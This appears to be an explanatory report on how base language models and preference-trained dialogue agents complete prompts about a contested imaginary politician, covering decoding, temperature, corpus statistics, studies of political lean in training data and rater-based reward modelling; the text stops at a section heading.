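# How base language models and fine-tuned dialogue agents complete prompts about contested people and things, and what neutrality instructions change

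## The Boris Frump example and the two systems it compares

Boris Frump is an imaginary politician whom some people adore and others detest. Shanahan (2022) invented him in *Talking About Large Language Models* to explain how a large language model completes a sentence about such a person. A large language model is a program that computes how likely each possible next word is after any stretch of text. ChatGPT and similar assistants are built around such a program. Shanahan thinks it is usually a mistake to take an assistant's description of a politician as the assistant's opinion, and Frump is one of the examples he uses to show why.

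The example compares how two systems might complete the prompt "Boris Frump is a". The first is a model trained only on a very large body of text. Shanahan imagines that it might offer two equally probable completions, "one highly complimentary, the other a crude anatomical allusion". A chat system built on this model would arbitrarily print one of them. The second is the same model after further training on the judgments of paid raters, whom the developers tell to favour politically neutral responses. Shanahan expects this model to give a milder completion than either of those, such as "a well-known politician".

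According to Shanahan, the person who typed the prompt into the first model was "really asking" which words are most likely to follow "Boris Frump is a", given the statistical distribution of words in the vast public corpus of human language. With the second model, the person was asking which words "that users and raters would most approve of" are most likely to follow. In neither case was the person asking what the model thinks of Frump.

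Shanahan applies the same analysis to prompts about the first person on the Moon, the nursery rhyme that begins "Twinkle twinkle", and where Tolkien's Frodo returned. The first concerns the real world, the second the words of a song, and the third an invented world, but the model performs the same operation on all of them. The Frump prompt differs because the people who wrote the corpus disagree about Frump, so no completion counts as the right one.

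Shanahan thinks the further training changes little. The result is still a model of human language, only "slightly skewed". He suggests thinking of it as a model trained on an enlarged corpus, to which somebody had added enough rater-approved text to outweigh the less favoured kind. He adds that, with an astronomical number of raters and geological amounts of time, approval alone could in principle turn a generator of random strings into an ordinary language model. *Talking about large language models* kept all of this when it was published in *Communications of the ACM* (Shanahan, 2024). Some evidence discussed below suggests that "slightly" understates the change.

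### Base models and dialogue agents

Strictly, a language model works on tokens, which are words, parts of words, punctuation marks and the like. The text it has received so far is the context. Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023), in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*, write the model as a conditional probability distribution,

$$P(w_{n+1} \mid w_1 \ldots w_n),$$

where $w_1$ to $w_n$ are the tokens of the context and $w_{n+1}$ is the next one. Training on the corpus is a long series of small corrections. At each position the model assigns probabilities to all possible next tokens, and the training procedure adjusts its parameters so that the token which did come next gets a higher probability. Nobody has to label anything, because the text supplies its own answers.

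A model that has had only this training is usually called a base model, though Shanahan calls it the "raw" model. *On the Methodological Pitfalls of Evaluating Base LLMs for Reasoning* (2025) makes the same distinction. It defines post-training as whatever developers do after this stage, and a model that has been through it is no longer a base model.

In Shanahan's example, a base model given the question of which country lies south of Rwanda may well continue with something other than an answer, because a question followed directly by its answer is uncommon in human writing. Plays and film scripts, however, are full of named speakers who ask and reply, so developers can get answers by laying out the prompt as a dialogue. Before the user's words, they place a hidden preamble that introduces a conversation between a human and a clever, knowledgeable AI agent and gives a few sample exchanges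 (what is 2+2, where was Einstein born). After the user's question, they add a cue for the agent's next line, which makes a reply the likeliest continuation. Shanahan and colleagues say that turning a language model into a dialogue agent takes a system that alternates the user's text with the model's and a prompt that sets up the conversation. Today's version of that prompt is the system prompt, which can be long. *Speech and Language Processing*, a standard textbook by Jurafsky and Martin (2026), puts the one for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 at 1,700 words.

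So a dialogue agent need not involve any further training, but nearly every one that the public uses does, and that training comes in two parts. In supervised fine-tuning, the model keeps learning to predict the next token, but on a collection of instructions paired with good responses. In preference training, raters, who may be people or other models, judge which of several outputs is better, and the training makes outputs of the preferred kind more likely. The best-known form is reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey, describes it as learning a reward, a number that stands for approval, from pairwise comparisons and then training the model to increase it. Lambert (2025), in a textbook also titled *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, treats RLHF as one of a larger family of methods, some of which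 learn directly from the comparisons without a separate reward model.

An actual base model and an actual dialogue agent differ in the preamble, the supervised fine-tuning and the preference training, whereas the two models in Shanahan's Frump example differ only in the preference training. If the actual systems complete the same prompt differently, the difference may come from the preamble or the supervised fine-tuning rather than from the raters' preferences.

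*Instruction-Tuned Language Models Cannot Sample from Distributions They Can Describe* (2026) had models draw repeatedly from five target distributions and measured how far their draws fell from the target, on a scale where 0 means a perfect match and 1 means no overlap. In all three model families tested, the tuned model did worse than its base counterpart, by 0.15 for Llama, 0.26 for Mistral and 0.34 for Qwen. The Mistral model, according to its public description, had supervised fine-tuning but no RLHF, so something other than rater approval caused its gap. Extra training alone doesn't explain the results either, because a Qwen model trained on trillions more tokens of ordinary, non-instruction text sampled about as well as its parent.

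The changes can also be large. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* (2026) tested how models choose a number from a range of thirty. In all 15 pairs of base and tuned models, the tuned one spread its choices less evenly. One base model chose 17 most often, with a probability of 17.8%, while its tuned counterpart chose 15 with a probability of 99.3%. Picking numbers is very different from describing politicians, so these figures may not carry over. But they suggest that a tuned model whose raters had no instructions about neutrality might choose the compliment nearly every time, or the insult nearly every time, rather than lean slightly towards one. Shanahan does not consider this possibility.

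### From probabilities to a printed sentence

A model assigns probabilities to single tokens, while the Frump example is about whole phrases. The link is multiplication. The probability of a continuation is the probability of its first token, times the probability of its second token given the first, and so on to the end:

$$P(x_1 \ldots x_T \mid \text{prompt}) = \prod_{t=1}^{T} P(x_t \mid \text{prompt}, x_1 \ldots x_{t-1}).$$

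Suppose a base model completes "Boris Frump is a" with praise 45% of the time, an insult 45% of the time and a neutral description 10% of the time. These numbers, like all later ones about Frump, are invented. Shanahan names only the praise and the insult. This report adds the neutral description so that later training has a neutral completion to make more likely. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models* (2026) describes such training as redistributing probability within what the base model already produces, since developers hold the trained model close to the original. Raters could not reward a phrase that the base model never produced.

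In the simplest version there is one phrase of each kind. After "Boris Frump is a", the model gives "national" a probability of 0.9 and "well-known" a probability of 0.1 (counting "well-known" as one token). After "national", it gives "treasure" and "disgrace" 0.5 each. After "well-known", it always gives "politician". Then "national treasure" has a probability of 0.9 × 0.5 = 0.45, "national disgrace" has the same, and "well-known politician" has 0.1 × 1 = 0.1. (Shanahan had a ruder insult in mind.)

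Software still has to choose a token at each step. One method, greedy decoding, always takes the most likely token. In this example it takes "national" every time, so the neutral description never appears, and then it reaches a tie between "treasure" and "disgrace". Exact ties rarely occur in real models. If "treasure" had 50.1% and "disgrace" 49.9%, greedy decoding would print "treasure" on every run. A user who tried the prompt a hundred times would see a hundred compliments and might conclude that the model admires Frump, even though the probabilities are almost evenly split. According to Jurafsky and Martin, developers of large models avoid greedy decoding because it produces generic and often repetitive text.

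The usual alternative is sampling, in which the software draws each token at random according to its probability, appends it to the context and repeats. Each whole continuation then has exactly the probability that the product formula assigns to it. Each run makes the arbitrary choice that Shanahan describes, and over many runs Frump is a treasure in 45% of the continuations, a disgrace in 45% and a politician in 10%.

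In *CTRL*, Keskar, McCann and colleagues (2019) question whether to sample at all, using a prompt about the capital of Australia. Their model gave Canberra the highest probability but left some for Sydney, Melbourne and other cities, so random sampling would sometimes print a wrong answer even though the model ranked the right one first. They preferred something close to greedy decoding, with a penalty for repetition. Their reasoning depends on the question having one correct answer. The Frump prompt doesn't have one, so always printing the more likely of two rival descriptions just hides the other.

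### Temperature

Most systems let the developer set a temperature, a number $T$ that sharpens or flattens the probabilities before the draw. It replaces each probability $p_i$ by

$$\frac{p_i^{1/T}}{\sum_j p_j^{1/T}}.$$

At $T = 1$ the probabilities don't change. Below 1, likely options become more probable and unlikely ones less so, and as $T$ approaches 0 sampling becomes greedy decoding. Above 1, the probabilities move closer together. In an example from Jurafsky and Martin with four candidate words, the most likely word has a probability of 0.44 at temperature 1, 0.59 at 0.5, 0.95 at 0.1 and 0.27 at 10.

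Lowering the temperature suppresses unlikely output, which can include moderate descriptions as well as odd and extreme ones. Suppose temperature is applied to the three Frump continuations as whole units, with the neutral description starting at 10%. A temperature of 0.5 squares each probability, giving 0.2025, 0.2025 and 0.01. Dividing by their sum, 0.415, gives 48.8%, 48.8% and 2.4%, so the neutral description loses about three quarters of its share. A temperature of 2 takes square roots instead, which raises the neutral description to 19.1%.

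| Temperature | Praise | Insult | Neutral | Neutral, with temperature applied token by token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 48.8% | 48.8% | 2.4% | 1.2% |
| 1 | 45% | 45% | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 40.5% | 40.5% | 19.1% | 25% |

Changing the temperature cannot make the praise more or less likely than the insult, because raising equal probabilities to the same power leaves them equal. It also cannot make the neutral description the most likely completion. As the temperature rises, the neutral description's probability approaches but never exceeds one third, the limit at which all three completions are equally likely regardless of the model's original probabilities.

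The last column is included because real systems apply temperature to each token in turn, which gives different results from sharpening whole answers. In *Reasoning with Sampling*, Karan and Du (2025) describe the equivalence of the two procedures as a common misconception and disprove it. Token-level temperature weighs a first token by the total probability of everything that could follow it, however finely that total splits up later. In the Frump example, "national" leads to two continuations of 45% each, so its probability at the first step is 90%. Squaring 0.9 and 0.1 leaves the neutral description with 1.2%, half its share when whole answers are sharpened. In a two-token example from *Sharpen Without Search* (2026), answers that begin with an uncertain token get a share of 0.213 when whole answers are sharpened and 0.308 when each token is sharpened in turn.

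A more serious complication is that people praise and insult politicians in many different words, while neutral descriptions tend to be stock phrases. Suppose that the 45% of praise consists of nine compliments at 5% each, that the insults divide in the same way, and that "a well-known politician" is a single phrase at 10%. The neutral phrase is then the most likely single continuation. Applying a temperature of 0.5 to whole continuations raises its probability from 10% to about 18%, and always choosing the most likely continuation would produce it every time.

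This does little to support the idea that likelier text is more neutral. The procedure favours fixed wording here, so if the most common set phrase about Frump were an insulting nickname, the same settings would produce the nickname. The temperature formula has no term for whether text takes sides, and any neutrality in the output depends on how people happen to phrase things. Developers who want neutral answers have to get them by other means.

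### The same words in different places

One of those methods is to change the text around the prompt, which requires no training. The words "Boris Frump is a" normally appear in a longer text, such as an encyclopedia entry, a fan page or an angry forum post, and each of these makes different continuations likely.

Kang, Wright and colleagues (2026), in *Pretrained Persona Mixture Models and Tandem Models for Human Simulation*, offer a useful way to think about this. They treat a base model as a mixture over the kinds of people who might be writing. If $c$ is the context, $u$ the next utterance and $z$ the state of the writer, then

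$$p(u \mid c) = \int p(u \mid c, z)\, p(z \mid c)\, dz.$$

The integral averages the probability that each possible writer would produce $u$, weighting each writer by how well they fit the context. With only three kinds of writer, the integral is a short sum, and we can use more invented numbers to illustrate how the 45/45/10 split could arise.

| Where the words appear | Share of the text about Frump | Praise | Insult | Neutral |
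|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fan page | 48% | 90% | 3% | 7% |
| Angry forum post | 48% | 3% | 90% | 7% |
| Encyclopedia entry | 4% | 9% | 9% | 82% |
| No indication | 100% | 45% | 45% | 10% |

Suppose an encyclopedia-style heading above the prompt raises the weight of the encyclopedia writer from 4% to 90%, with the fan and the critic at 5% each. The probability of the neutral description then increases from 10% to 74.5%, without any change to the model or any input from raters.

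Real models behave this way. Keskar and colleagues' *CTRL* model was trained on passages labelled by source, so a user could keep the prompt fixed and change only the label. Given "Anarchism is" and the Wikipedia label, it gave a definition, "a political philosophy that advocates the abolition of all forms of hierarchy". With the label for books, it continued the same prompt with "the only true and practical form of Socialism". Given "My neighbor is", it described the neighbor as a jerk under the label for a relationships forum and as threatening to sue under the label for a legal forum. The researchers also used the model to rank the likely sources of a sentence, and even adding or removing the full stop after "Global warming is a lie" changed the ranking.

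Those are hand-picked samples. *BOLD* (2021) had several models complete thousands of sentence openings from Wikipedia, on subjects that included religions and political ideologies. One of the models, *CTRL*, ran with its Wikipedia label and with labels for two Reddit forums, one for debating opinions and one for passing thoughts. An automatic classifier then scored the tone. The forum labels gave more positive and more negative text, and less neutral text, as in the Frump example. The classifier agreed with human judges only about 80% of the time, so the direction of the result is more reliable than its exact size.

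*CTRL* had explicit labels to learn from, which ordinary models lack. Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) tested both kinds of model in *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*. They note that web pages about Tim Cook, then Apple's chief executive, range from memes to biographies, and that standard training treats them all alike. They trained one model with each document's web address in front of it and another without, then had both generate text after the address of the English Wikipedia. The average toxicity of the output fell for both models, but more for the one trained with addresses. Lower toxicity doesn't establish neutrality, but even an ordinary base model evidently learns enough about sources for a single address to shift its tone.

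Context probably affects a dialogue agent less than a base model. Kang and colleagues argue that post-training aims to produce one consistent voice, so the personality behind the text depends much less on what came before. They compared base models with their tuned counterparts on five collections of conversations. The base models gave human replies about the same probability per token as their own output, while the tuned models gave their own output a much higher probability than the human replies. If that carries over to the Frump example, a fan-page heading would change the base model's completion a lot and the agent's only a little.

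All this complicates the comparison in the thought experiment. A mild answer about Frump is weak evidence that raters influenced it, because a base model given the right heading would produce one too. Shanahan's two equally probable completions are also specific to the bare prompt. He says that a dialogue agent built on the raw model would pick one of them arbitrarily, but such an agent comes with a preamble about a clever and knowledgeable assistant, which may well change the odds.

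The example involves three claims. The first is that a base model's output reflects the statistics of its training text. This holds only if the model has learned the proportions in that text accurately, and even then those proportions may not match public opinion. The second is that telling raters to favour neutral answers will make a neutral continuation the likely one, which developers can test by training models. The third is that neither the insult nor "a well-known politician" is anybody's opinion. Shanahan bases this claim on an argument about what it takes to have beliefs, so the example's figures of 45, 45 and 10 cannot settle it.

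## What a base model's probabilities describe

The probability a base model gives a continuation is an estimate of a corpus statistic, which is a count or share of what occurs in a body of text. If "Boris Frump is a" occurs 2,000 times in the training text and "national treasure" comes next 900 times, its share is 45%, and the model's probability for "national treasure" is an estimate of that share.

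The small corrections of training push the model's probabilities towards these shares, because they reduce a penalty: the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the token that came next. If $f_i$ is the share of continuation $i$ in the text and $p_i$ is the model's probability for it, the average penalty is

$$-\sum_i f_i \log p_i,$$

which is smallest when every $p_i$ equals $f_i$. With shares of 45%, 45% and 10%, a model that matches them has an average penalty of 0.95. A model that gives the praise 90% and the other two continuations 5% each has a penalty of 1.70. A base model that favoured Frump more than its training text does would therefore predict that text less well, and further training would tend to correct it.

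Most prompts never occur word for word in the training text, so the model can't simply store the share of each continuation. Shanahan stresses that the model represents a very complex distribution from which users can sample, rather than cutting and pasting fragments of its training text. If few people have written about a politician, the probabilities will mostly reflect what people write about similar politicians.

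### Frequency, belief, truth and the speaker's own view

How often people write that Frump is a disgrace, how many people believe it, whether it is true, and whether a particular speaker believes it are separate questions, and the answer to one does not determine the answer to another.

How often a claim appears in text doesn't show how many people believe it or whether it is true. Nearly everyone believes that Frump has two ears, but people rarely write it. Many people write that Frodo returned to the Shire without believing it happened. A rumour that Frump was born abroad may appear in thousands of posts, while the birth certificate that refutes it is held in one archive. Belief is also an unreliable guide to truth, since many people think that Sydney is the capital of Australia.

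The speaker's own view can differ from all three. Frump's press secretary may call him a "national treasure" in every press release but privately think he is a fool. His sister may adore him even though most of the country does not, and believe that he won an election he lost.

Training text gives the model direct evidence only of how often people write something. Belief and truth affect the model only through what people write, but they often affect that a great deal. The model is likely to name Neil Armstrong as the first person on the Moon because so many people who knew the answer have written it. Similarly, Shanahan writes that when the most likely continuation of a reasoning problem is the right answer, that is because it is a likely collective response, even if few individuals would have given it. Frequency is not much help in deciding whether Frump is a treasure or a disgrace, because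 no body of experts has settled the question and the text just records that people disagree.

### Many writers, unequally represented

Shanahan says it would be a mistake to expect a language model to respond like an "average" person. An enormous population produced the model's training text, so the model can draw on expertise that no single person has. It may also rarely sound like the typical member of that population.

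Suppose that 100 people in a country of 1,000 adore Frump, 100 detest him and 800 have no strong view. The fans and critics write nine posts each. A quarter of the others write one neutral post each, and the rest write nothing. That makes 900 posts of praise, 900 of insult and 200 neutral ones, the 45/45/10 split in the example. In a poll of the same country, 80% of people would say they have no strong view. The same 2,000 posts could have come from a country where 450 people adore Frump, 450 detest him, 100 are neutral and everyone writes two posts, so it is impossible to tell from the shares alone which country produced them.

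Developers then decide which of the posts the model sees. Many start from Common Crawl, a nonprofit's archive of web pages. Its main crawl engineer, quoted in Baack's *Common Crawl's Impact on Generative AI* (2024), calls it "absolutely not true" that the archive contains the entire web. For *The FineWeb Datasets*, Penedo, Kydlíček and colleagues (2024) built a 15-trillion-token corpus from 96 snapshots of the archive. Two widely used later corpora keep far less of what they start with. Their filters, which use a model to judge quality, remove 90% of the data, according to *Nemotron-CC* (Su, Kong and colleagues, 2025).

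If a filter of this kind rejected nine in ten of the posts by Frump's fans and critics as badly written and kept all the neutral ones, 90 posts of praise, 90 of insult and 200 neutral ones would remain. Neutral posts would then make up 53% of the total, without any rater or neutrality instruction. Real filters may or may not do this to political text, but the evidence below suggests that they change the overall direction of a corpus less than one might fear.

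### One model in many voices

If a base model can imitate many writers, a prompt that identifies the writer should bring out that writer's view. Argyle, Busby and colleagues tested this on GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, in *Out of One, Many* (2022). They turned each real survey respondent's demographic details into a short first-person backstory and had the model continue it.

One of their tests closely resembles the Frump prompt. The backstory gave the speaker's ideology, party, race, sex and sometimes income and age, and ended with a request for four words that describe supporters of one of the two main American parties. When the speaker was a white, male "strong Republican", the model's four words for Democrats were liberal, socialist, communist and atheist. When the same model, with the same parameters, was given a Hispanic, male "strong Democrat", its four words for Republicans were ignorant,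 racist, misogynist and homophobic.

The researchers then had 2,873 people judge 7,675 such lists, some written by GPT-3 and some by the human respondents. The judges thought 61.7% of the human lists and 61.2% of GPT-3's were written by humans. They guessed the writer's party correctly for 60.1% of the human lists and 52.8% of GPT-3's, against 33% by chance. So GPT-3's lists carried a little less information about the supposed writer, but still a lot.

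In a second test, the model completed a sentence about how the speaker had voted for president. Across the 2012, 2016 and 2020 elections, its completions agreed with the respondents' reported votes in 85% to 89% of cases. For strong partisans the figure was 97% each time, but the backstory had already given the speaker's party, which made the vote easier to predict. For independents it was 59%, 62% and 53%, not much better than chance. Argyle and colleagues point out that political scientists also find independents hard to predict. The model may also do worse on independents because people without strong allegiances write less about politics, like the 800 people with no strong view of Frump, but the study did not test this.

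Argyle and colleagues conclude that such a model contains "not one bias but many" in effect: it can be biased for a group or against it, depending on the speaker. They also saw that the mix of speakers was wrong, since internet users do not represent the voting population. Their remedy was to separate the two parts of the problem. If $V$ is a vote and $B$ a backstory, the model's overall vote shares are

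$$P(V) = \int P(V \mid B)\, P(B)\, dB.$$

The model supplies $P(V \mid B)$, how a given sort of person votes. For $P(B)$, how common each sort of person is, the researchers used a nationally representative survey instead of the mix in the training text, because a base model's unprompted output does not work like a poll. The combined estimate of the Republican share for 2016 was 43.2%, against 47.7% in the survey. For 2020, after GPT-3's training text ended, the estimate was 47.2%, against 41.2% in the survey.

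Researchers still use base models in this way. To simulate one speaker in a conversation, Kang and colleagues give the model the earlier turns followed by that speaker's label, with no instructions, and let it continue.

### Measuring the politics of training text

While Argyle and colleagues compared a model with people, Ceron, Nikolaev and colleagues (2025), in *What Is The Political Content in LLMs' Pre- and Post-Training Data?*, compared models with their training text. They chose Pythia, Falcon2 and OLMo 3, whose training texts are public and do not overlap. For OLMo 3 they also had the data for supervised fine-tuning and for direct preference optimization (DPO), which trains a model directly on pairs of better and worse answers.

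They drew random samples of 500,000 documents from OLMo 3's main corpus and 200,000 from each of the others, except the DPO data, which they processed whole. They excluded code, mathematics and documents that were not in English. Two language models, Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5, then labelled each document as left-leaning, right-leaning or neutral. When one label was left-leaning and the other right-leaning, they used Gemma's. On news articles that human experts had rated, the two models identified 75% of the right-leaning articles but only 59% of the left-leaning ones, so the left-leaning counts below are probably too low.

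| Training text | Model and stage | Left | Right | Left per right | Correlation with the model's stances |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dolma 3 | OLMo 3, pretraining | 3.84% | 2.17% | 1.77 | 0.92 |
| Dolmino 3 | OLMo 3, late pretraining | 3.06% | 1.85% | 1.66 | 0.91 |
| RefinedWeb | Falcon2, pretraining | 3.13% | 1.38% | 2.27 | 0.88 |
| The Pile | Pythia, pretraining | 4.46% | 1.75% | 2.55 | 0.66 (not significant) |
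| SFT mix | OLMo 3, supervised fine-tuning | 2.27% | 0.36% | 6.28 | 0.96 |
| DPO mix | OLMo 3, preference training | 1.88% | 0.42% | 4.46 | 0.93 |

Left-leaning documents outnumber right-leaning ones in every collection. More than nine in ten documents are neutral, mostly because they have nothing to do with politics. The two post-training collections contain less political text than the others, but their political text is more one-sided.

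As a check, the researchers looked at which news outlets the pretraining documents came from. Among documents from outlets with a known slant, 80% to 86% came from left-leaning ones. The check is weak because 74 of the 94 outlets on the list (79%) were left-leaning.

The last column of the table comes from a finer measurement. A third language model, GPT-5.4 mini, labelled documents as supporting or opposing eight policy positions: more environmental protection, a larger welfare state, a liberal society, an open foreign policy, free-market economics, law and order, restrictive public finances and restrictive migration. With $S$ supporting and $O$ opposing documents, the text's stance on an issue is

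$$\frac{S - O}{S + O}.$$

In the Pile, for example, 1,061 documents supported more environmental protection and 313 opposed it, which gives a score of 0.54. For law and order, 1,140 documents were in favor and 1,568 were against, which gives −0.16.

To compare the models numerically, Ceron and colleagues used 239 statements from European voting advice websites, such as one in favour of free childcare for at least three days a week. They put each statement in six wordings, including a negated and a reversed one, and combined each wording with 12 instructions. They then sampled 30 answers to each combination at temperature 1, which gave 2,160 answers per statement. Averaging the answers on an issue gives a score between −1 and 1, and a score near 0 means that the model's answers kept switching sides.

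Like the training texts, most of the models favoured the welfare state, environmental protection, a liberal society and an open foreign policy, and opposed free-market economics, restrictive public finances and restrictive migration. Most of the texts and most of the models had only a weak stance on law and order. The average correlation between text and model was 0.88.

The base models gave a much weaker signal than this average suggests. Pythia had no statistically significant stance on four of the eight issues, and Falcon2 and OLMo 3's base model had none on two. Pythia also leaned slightly towards restrictive migration, although the Pile leans slightly against it. Many of Pythia's answers were invalid, and the confidence interval for its correlation runs from −0.09 to 0.93. A correlation can be high even when the stances are weak, because it only measures whether a model is relatively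 more favourable on the issues where the text is. Dividing every score for OLMo 3's base model by ten would leave its correlation at 0.92.

The researchers could follow only OLMo 3 of the three through training. Its stances kept the same direction at every stage and differed only in strength. The correlation rose from 0.91 or 0.92 to 0.96 after supervised fine-tuning, then fell to 0.93 after DPO and was the same in the finished assistant. The fine-tuning data had a stronger stance than the pretraining texts on five of the eight issues, and the DPO data had a stronger one on three. Ceron and colleagues take these results to suggest that pretraining already establishes the match between text and model.

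### Why the correlation does not establish a cause

Each correlation is calculated from only eight points, one per issue. Even the significant correlations have wide confidence intervals, such as 0.46 to 0.98 for Falcon2. The average covers seven pairs of text and model, but five of them use versions of OLMo 3, so they are not seven independent confirmations.

A bigger problem is that the pretraining texts take such similar stances on the eight issues, with an average correlation of 0.96 between texts. Falcon2's stances correlate at 0.88 with those of RefinedWeb, which correlate at 0.956 with those of Dolma 3. These two figures imply that Falcon2's correlation with Dolma 3 is between 0.70 and 0.98, although Falcon2 never trained on Dolma 3. A high correlation between a model and its own training text is therefore poor evidence that this text, rather than some other influence with the same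 politics, produced the model's stances.

Ceron and colleagues describe their correlations as "associative rather than causal", and say that the correlations do not show that changing the data would change the model in proportion. To show that, someone would have to train the same model on deliberately altered text and measure the result.

*It's the humans, not the data* (2026) compares base models with their tuned counterparts on questions about international conflicts, such as whose military action was justified. It concludes that geopolitical bias is instead introduced by post-training, and that the language of the prompt can amplify it. The two studies may conflict less than their titles suggest. They cover different subjects, and base models answer such questions so inconsistently that a weak lean would be easy to miss. In OLMo 3, too, the stances became stronger after pretraining. Both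 sets of results would fit a weak lean that comes from the corpus and is strengthened by later training, though neither study establishes this.

### How raw is a base model today?

Everything so far assumes that humans wrote the training text. That was nearly true when Shanahan wrote about the "raw" model in 2022, but it is much less true now. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (2026) estimates that about one in four crawlable web pages contained AI-generated or AI-edited text in August 2026, and that the share was rising faster than before.

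Some of this text gets into base models' training data unintentionally. In a statement reproduced in Stanford CRFM's *DeepSeek Transparency Report*, the Chinese developer DeepSeek says that it trained V3's base model only on ordinary web pages and e-books, but that some of those pages contained many answers generated by OpenAI's models. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) used OpenAI's older davinci-002 as a relatively "clean" base model, because nobody can rule out that newer ones, such as Llama and Mistral, were trained on other models' output.

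Developers also add such text on purpose. Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, call synthetic data a standard component of training. Pretraining now often ends with mid-training, a shorter stage on selected text. A model that has gone through this stage is still a base model under the definition in *On the Methodological Pitfalls of Evaluating Base LLMs for Reasoning*. The pool of mid-training text for OLMo 2 included 17 billion tokens of instruction data, according to *OLMo-Detect* (2026). Its successor's mid-training used 100 billion tokens, of which about 6% were instruction data, including part of a collection made for supervised fine-tuning, according to the developers' own report, *Olmo 3* (2025). The report also lists reasoning transcripts from other companies' models.

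This is the "Dolmino 3" in the table above. Ceron and colleagues find the same political direction in OLMo 3's base model as in the finished assistant, which could be partly because the base model had already been trained on some of the same kind of data.

A base model trained on such text sometimes answers like an assistant. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, a 2024 post on the forum LessWrong, three base models refused an average of 48% of 100 harmful requests, while their chat versions refused 90%. One base model, LLaMA 1, was trained on text that predates ChatGPT and still refused about half. Its refusals were short and blunt, while many from the two newer models read like a chatbot's. Human text is evidently enough to make a refusal likely. The newer models may well have learned the chatbot phrasing from chatbots' text, although LLaMA 1's lower capability could also explain the difference.

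Šekrst (2026), in *Who Put the I in AI?*, found much less of the assistant in a base model. She counted the phrase "as an AI language model" in several training collections. It never occurred in the Pile, and it occurred 0.28 times per billion tokens in a version of Dolma that she used to approximate OLMo 2's pretraining text. In OLMo 2's instruction data, the rate was between 2,400 and 2,900 per billion. She then sampled continuations from a small OLMo 2 base model throughout its training. About 29% of them mentioned an AI in the third person, but when she asked the model a question directly, it wrote as an AI only 0.8% of the time. Most of the first-person cases came from prompts that began a story about a chatbot.

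Other results vary from model to model. In *Sharpening Tax in Post-Training* (2026), six of eight base models scored zero on a test of calling software tools unless the researchers adapted the format, but two recent Qwen3.5 base models produced usable calls in the chat format without adaptation. In *Steering grids for sparse-autoencoder features* (2026), an older and smaller Qwen base model produced gibberish when prompted in chat format. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) took the internal pattern that marks the assistant character in two tuned models and strengthened it in their base versions. The base models then tended to write as helpful kinds of people, which suggests that the association with being an AI comes mostly from post-training.

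The main consequence for Frump is that a base model may now give the neutral description more often than the human writers did. Suppose that a quarter of the text about him comes from dialogue agents that always call him "a well-known politician", and that the rest is still 45% praise, 45% insult and 10% neutral. The neutral description then has a share of 32.5%, and the praise and the insult have 33.75% each. Real AI text is surely less uniform, but the web has begun to resemble the corpus that Shanahan imagined, in which rater-approved text is added.

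One way to find out how much this matters is to train a model on text from before chatbots existed. *Introducing talkie* (Levine, Duvenaud and Radford, 2026) describes a base model trained on 260 billion tokens of English from before 1931, and a twin of the same design trained on the modern web. Some later text slipped into the older model's training data, and it learned a few details about the United Nations. Researchers could still run a good test by prompting both models about a politician who was already controversial in 1930 and comparing the shares of praise, insult and neutral description, though a century of changing opinion would account for part of any difference.

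### Does a slanted corpus make a slanted model?

One could object that if the training text leans one way on most issues and the model's answers lean the same way, it seems like hair-splitting to attribute the slant to the text and not the model. Bathroom scales that always read two kilos too heavy are biased, no matter who caused the fault.

Much of this is right. A lean is a tendency in the stances a model expresses, and a base model can have one. Tracing the lean to the corpus explains it but doesn't remove it, and a user who types a bare prompt still gets a slanted mix of stances, whatever its origin.

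A base model that leans towards one side doesn't necessarily take that side. The Pile contains 2.55 left-leaning documents for every right-leaning one. If a base model's political continuations followed that ratio, 72% would lean left and 28% would lean right. A person who holds a view does not sincerely assert the opposite 28% of the time. The lean also depends on the prompt, unlike the error in scales that read two kilos too heavy whoever stands on them. A few words of backstory were enough to turn GPT-3's description of a party from friendly to hostile. A base model's fixed properties are closer to a set of conditional tendencies, one for each kind of speaker and setting, and its overall lean depends on how often each kind comes up.

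This reply works less well for dialogue agents. If post-training narrows the mixture towards a single voice, as Kang and colleagues argue, the opposite side appears less often and changing the context does less to bring it back. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) discusses the view that a base model "does not care or have values" (a phrase quoted from Kulveit) and that the assistant is just one character the model can play. On that view, any preference for harmless tasks should appear only in the assistant's turns. In the tuned models tested, the preference also affected the words they predicted for the user, so the training had changed more than the assistant's turns.

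## How rater approval changes which continuation is likely

In preference training, a rater usually sees two continuations of the same prompt and picks the better one. No one specifies what probability a continuation such as "a well-known politician" should have, so developers use the raters' choices to change the probabilities in two steps. They fit a reward to the choices, then train the model to earn more reward without moving too far from the base model. Both steps have simple formulas, so the 45/45/10 split in the Frump example is enough to calculate how much a given amount of approval changes the probabilities.

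### From comparisons to a reward

The usual formula for the first step is the Bradley-Terry model. It gives every continuation $y$ a number $r(y)$, its reward, and assumes that a rater who compares continuations $a$ and $b$ picks $a$ with probability

$$P(a \text{ over } b) = \frac{e^{r(a)}}{e^{r(a)} + e^{r(b)}},$$

where $e$ is the constant 2.718. Only the gap between the two rewards matters, since adding the same amount to both leaves the probability unchanged. If raters pick $a$ with probability $p$, the gap is

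$$r(a) - r(b) = \log \frac{p}{1-p}.$$

Suppose raters choose the neutral description of Frump over the praise 75% of the time. They choose it three times as often as the praise, so the reward gap between the two is log 3, or about 1.10. The gap is zero at 50%, 0.20 at 55%, and 2.94 at 95%. A unanimous preference would make the gap infinite, so Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, add a small penalty on large rewards to keep it finite.

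In RLHF, the rewards come from a reward model, a neural network that can score text no rater has seen. Developers usually build it from a language model and train it to predict the raters' picks, using the same penalty that trains a base model to predict the next token.

Real raters often disagree. *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (Korbak, Perez and Buckley, 2022) cites two early RLHF projects in which pairs of raters agreed 68% and 72% of the time. If every comparison were equally close, 68% agreement would mean that 80% of raters pick the more popular response, because 0.8² + 0.2² = 0.68. Some comparisons are surely easier than that and others nearly even, so preference rates of 55%, 75% and 95% are all realistic.

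### From the reward to new probabilities

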